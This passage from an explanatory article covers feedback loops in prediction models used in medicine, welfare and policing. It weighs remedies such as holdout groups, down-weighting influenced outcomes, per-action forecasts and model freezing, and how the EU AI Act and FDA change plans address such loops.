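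Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated how large the group should be for their pre-eclampsia example. They assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years, or 400,000 pregnancies per model. Using synthetic data that resembled the real data, they estimated that a group of 10,271 women, 2.6% of the total, would result in the fewest cases, about 8,170 over the five years. A second estimation method gave a group of 13,313 women and almost the same number of cases. They advise erring on the large side, because the total harm can rise faster when the group is too small than when it is too large.

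By the paper's figures, withholding the score from the doctors of the 10,271 women would lead to perhaps 20 to 30 more cases of pre-eclampsia. Larger health systems need to withhold it for a smaller share of their patients. Under a common assumption about how models improve with more data, the best group size grows with the square root of the population, so a system with four times as many pregnancies would need a group only twice as large.

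The ethical objection is that doctors should use whatever information helps the patient they are treating. Researchers usually answer this objection to randomised trials by saying that nobody yet knows which treatment is better. That defence isn't available here, because a hospital would have no reason to use the score unless it believed the score helped.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* accepts this and argues instead that patients in the group can still have every treatment and their doctors still assess them. The hospital also has no harmless option, since it must either let the model go out of date, retrain it on outcomes the model has changed, or withhold it from some people. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that a holdout group confines the harm to its members, while the other two options make the score less accurate for everyone.

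How convincing this is depends on the score. The ethics paper defends a holdout group for SPARRA, a Scottish score that predicts emergency hospital admission within a year, because GPs weigh it alongside much other information and any harm from its absence is likely to be small and slow. The paper rejects one for a sepsis alert that recalculates patients' risk every 15 minutes, because a missed alert could be fatal and the patients are too ill to consent. The scores that are most dangerous to withhold also do the most damage when they are wrong, so holdout groups are least acceptable for the scores that most need accurate updates.

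Asking for volunteers would answer part of the objection, but volunteers differ from other patients, and a model trained on them would work less well for the others. Randomising whole hospitals instead would give everyone in a hospital the same care, though care would then depend on where people live. It would also avoid a problem with randomising individual patients, where doctors who see scores for some patients may learn whom the model tends to flag and apply that knowledge to the rest. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials of this kind for testing whether a model helps patients. They acknowledge that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may need updating again.

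The objection mostly doesn't apply to fraud scores. Hiding a claimant's score from staff doesn't harm the claimant, and may spare them some undeserved suspicion. The drawback is for the agency, whose staff will choose some checks less well.

### Leaving out outcomes that the model influenced

An operator who has no random group can drop the affected records or give them less weight. Suppose a hospital has 100 records for one type of patient from before it introduced a model, with 40 deaths. It has another 900 from afterwards, when doctors withheld treatment because of the model's forecasts and 60% of the patients died. A model that weights all the records equally will put the risk of death at 58%. If the later records count for a tenth as much, the figure is 49%. Dropping them gives 40%, which is correct for patients who get the treatment, but with only 100 records left the margin of error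 is about ten points either way.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* recommends such down-weighting but notes that it leaves the model with less to learn from. According to the paper, the model's forecasts would at best be no more self-fulfilling than those doctors already make, because the older records contain the results of doctors' decisions to stop treatment.

In the simulations described earlier, leaving out every newly flagged patient was the most effective remedy that Adam and colleagues tried on hospital data, but Vaid and colleagues couldn't fully restore their models by removing the patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction. The two teams simulated different loops. Adam and colleagues modeled false alarms that turn into recorded deaths, so the flagged records were mostly wrong and dropping them did little harm. In the loop that Vaid and colleagues modeled, alerts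 save lives, so dropping the patients who were helped removed many of the sickest from the data.

Dropping flagged cases from the retraining data also effectively freezes the model for those people. If a better treatment came along, the model's risk scores would not reflect it, because the data would exclude every high-risk patient who received it.

The operator must also know which outcomes the model influenced. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that this is usually possible in medicine. A record may show that a patient had an operation, but it seldom shows how much the score contributed to the decision to operate.

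### Predicting the outcome of each possible action

A model can instead make a separate forecast for each option the doctor has. For the patient with severe lung failure, it would estimate the chance of survival with ECMO and the chance without it, and doctors could base the decision on the difference. The asthma problem would disappear too, because the model would have to estimate the risk with intensive care separately from the risk without it.

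The earlier example of a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission shows how this breaks the loop. Doctors took 800 of every 1,000 users off the drug, and the retrained model, which didn't account for the change, put users' risk at 12%. A model trained with data on who stopped would still estimate the risk at 10% without the drug and 20% with it, however many people doctors took off the drug.

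This relies on doctors having chosen more or less blindly among similar patients. Suppose they had instead kept the 200 frailest patients on the drug, and that these patients' risk was 30% with it and 20% without. The other 800 would have a risk of 7.5% after stopping. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the drug adds 22.5 percentage points, when it really adds 10 for everyone. If the records include frailty, an analyst can correct for it, for example by weighting each patient by the inverse of the chance of getting the treatment they got, the same calculation as for the police patrols. Otherwise, the analyst can't detect the mistake from the data.

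Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach but say that it ideally needs data from randomised trials. It also fails where nobody in a group gets the treatment, as with the transplant patients below the ECMO cut-off. The ethics paper on holdout groups argues that no part of the health system yet records treatments and the reasons for them completely enough. Regulation is another obstacle in Britain, where a model that prescribes a response to its scores counts as a medical device, according to Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues. Many developers avoid that classification by offering their scores for information only.

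### Human labels, fresh starts and penalties

Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on the bias that can build up when models label some of their own training data, which gives a rough estimate of how much human labeling is needed to contain it. If people label four fifths of the data instead of one fifth, the limit falls from 5 times a single model's error to 1.25 times. If each round adds 100,000 examples and each label takes a minute, the extra labeling takes 1,000 hours per round.

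The labels have to be independent of the model. Reviewers who work with the model may defer to it or pick up its bias. People who don't work with it would be safer reviewers, but a welfare agency's only experts may be the caseworkers who use it every day.

In the language-model experiments by Roe and colleagues, restarting each round of training from the original model mostly stopped traits from growing. However, anything useful the later versions learned has to be learned again. A restart also doesn't remove contaminated data. The invented welfare agency's error still grew even though it trained a new model from scratch in every round.

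Hardt's penalty on large scores can stop a runaway, but the operator has to accept scores that are too low. In the lending example, a penalty of 1 produced scores of half the true default rates. A lender would be tempted to double them before setting interest rates. Because the penalty halves what the model learns from each round, doubling the scores would cancel it, and the scores that the lender uses would settle where they would have without a penalty. The penalty only works if the lender responds more mildly to borrowers with high scores.

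### Freezing the model or switching it off

An operator can also refuse to retrain, which is already normal in medicine. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) explains that developers usually lock a model when it goes into use, and that there are few examples of anyone updating one later. Loops that depend on retraining may therefore be much rarer in hospitals today than the number of papers about them suggests.

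How much accuracy a frozen model loses depends on how fast the world changes. At the children's hospital in Perth, the unchanged model's bed forecasts were off by more than ten beds a day by the end. In Scotland, the results were better. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, trained a version of SPARRA on data up to May 2014 and tested it at five dates between May 2015 and May 2017. Its AUC did not fall significantly. The health service still had to recalculate people's scores as their records changed, because a score computed once became less accurate over the next two or three years. The test ended before COVID-19, so it covers a fairly calm period.

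Even if a frozen model stays accurate, keeping it means going without a better one. Scotland ran the third version of SPARRA without an update from 2013 to 2023. Researchers compared it with a new fourth version by looking at the 50,000 people each version rated riskiest. The new version's group included about 4,000 more people who went on to have an emergency admission or die.

The fourth version had learned from patients whose GPs could already see the third version's scores, so it might underestimate the risk of anyone those GPs had helped. As a simple precaution, Liley, Bohner and colleagues suggest showing GPs whichever of the two scores is higher. In the drug example, GPs would keep seeing the original 20% instead of the misleading 12%, and admissions would stay at 12% instead of rising to 18.4%. The combined score was slightly less accurate than the fourth version alone.

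This precaution suits self-cancelling loops, where the danger is a score that is too low. A welfare agency that took the higher score would preserve every inflated score that any version had produced. Taking the lower score would make more sense there, but it would miss some fraud that only the new model could detect.

Freezing a model doesn't stop every loop. The frozen model that added a point for each earlier check kept raising scores because the agency kept making new checks. Removing the count of earlier checks from the model's inputs would stop the rise, but it would also discard whatever those checks had correctly revealed.

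Rosenthal and colleagues instead want medical AI to learn continually from patients' outcomes and users' feedback, with constant monitoring. They argue that a hospital can learn from a fall in performance without knowing its cause. This is risky in a feedback loop. If alerts prevent the deaths they predict, they will look like false alarms, and a system that learns from those outcomes will learn to stop giving them. The proposal is safer as a trial with a control group, which they also discuss. They accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in dangerous applications or where no human is involved.

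Switching a system off ends its feedback loop but also removes any benefit the system provided. Amsterdam lost little when it ended Smart Check, which had done no better than caseworkers. An agency like the one in Grimon and Mills's trial, where access to a score helped staff protect children, would lose much more. The old records also remain after the system is switched off, so staff who rely on a file full of earlier investigations can continue the pattern themselves.

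### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming feedback loops. Article 15(4), as adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they go into use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loop. It isn't clear that this covers a model that stays fixed for a year until a new version replaces it. Article 10 helps fill that gap by requiring developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs.

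Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, which include many medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

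Developers who follow official technical standards will be presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to assess a person's risk of committing a crime. It allows tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban doesn't depend on whether a score rises through its own use.

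The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes a maker intends, how it will carry out and test them, and their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Rosenthal and colleagues welcome the FDA's guidance on these plans. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues had earlier warned that an American approach allowing updates without fresh approval could let bias from retraining go unnoticed.

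The table covers how these rules would have affected some of the cases described earlier, if they had applied at the time and place.

| Case | Closest rule | Would it have caught the loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare-benefit model, described as self-learning | Articles 10 and 15(4) | Probably, if the model learned from its own checks |
| PredPol's maps of risky squares | None, because the ban and the high-risk categories for policing concern people | No |
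| Chicago's list of people | Ban on crime prediction | It would probably have stopped the list, loop or no loop |
| Frozen score that counts earlier checks | Article 15(4) | Probably not, because the model doesn't learn |
| ECMO model retrained on patients who were refused ECMO | Articles 10 and 15(4), or an FDA change plan | Only if somebody tested it on outcomes it hadn't influenced |

The most closely studied loop, in police patrols, is thus the one that the European rules miss most clearly.

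In the ECMO case, a change plan might allow retraining whenever the new model fits the latest records at least as well as the old one. The update would pass that test because the retrained model predicts no survivors among the transplant patients and the records contain none. To catch the error, the plan would have to require a comparison with hospitals that still offered those patients ECMO. TRIPOD+AI, the main guideline for publishing medical prediction models, is voluntary, and Balcarcel and colleagues point out that it doesn't require researchers to report how a model's predictions and the resulting treatment might affect its later performance.
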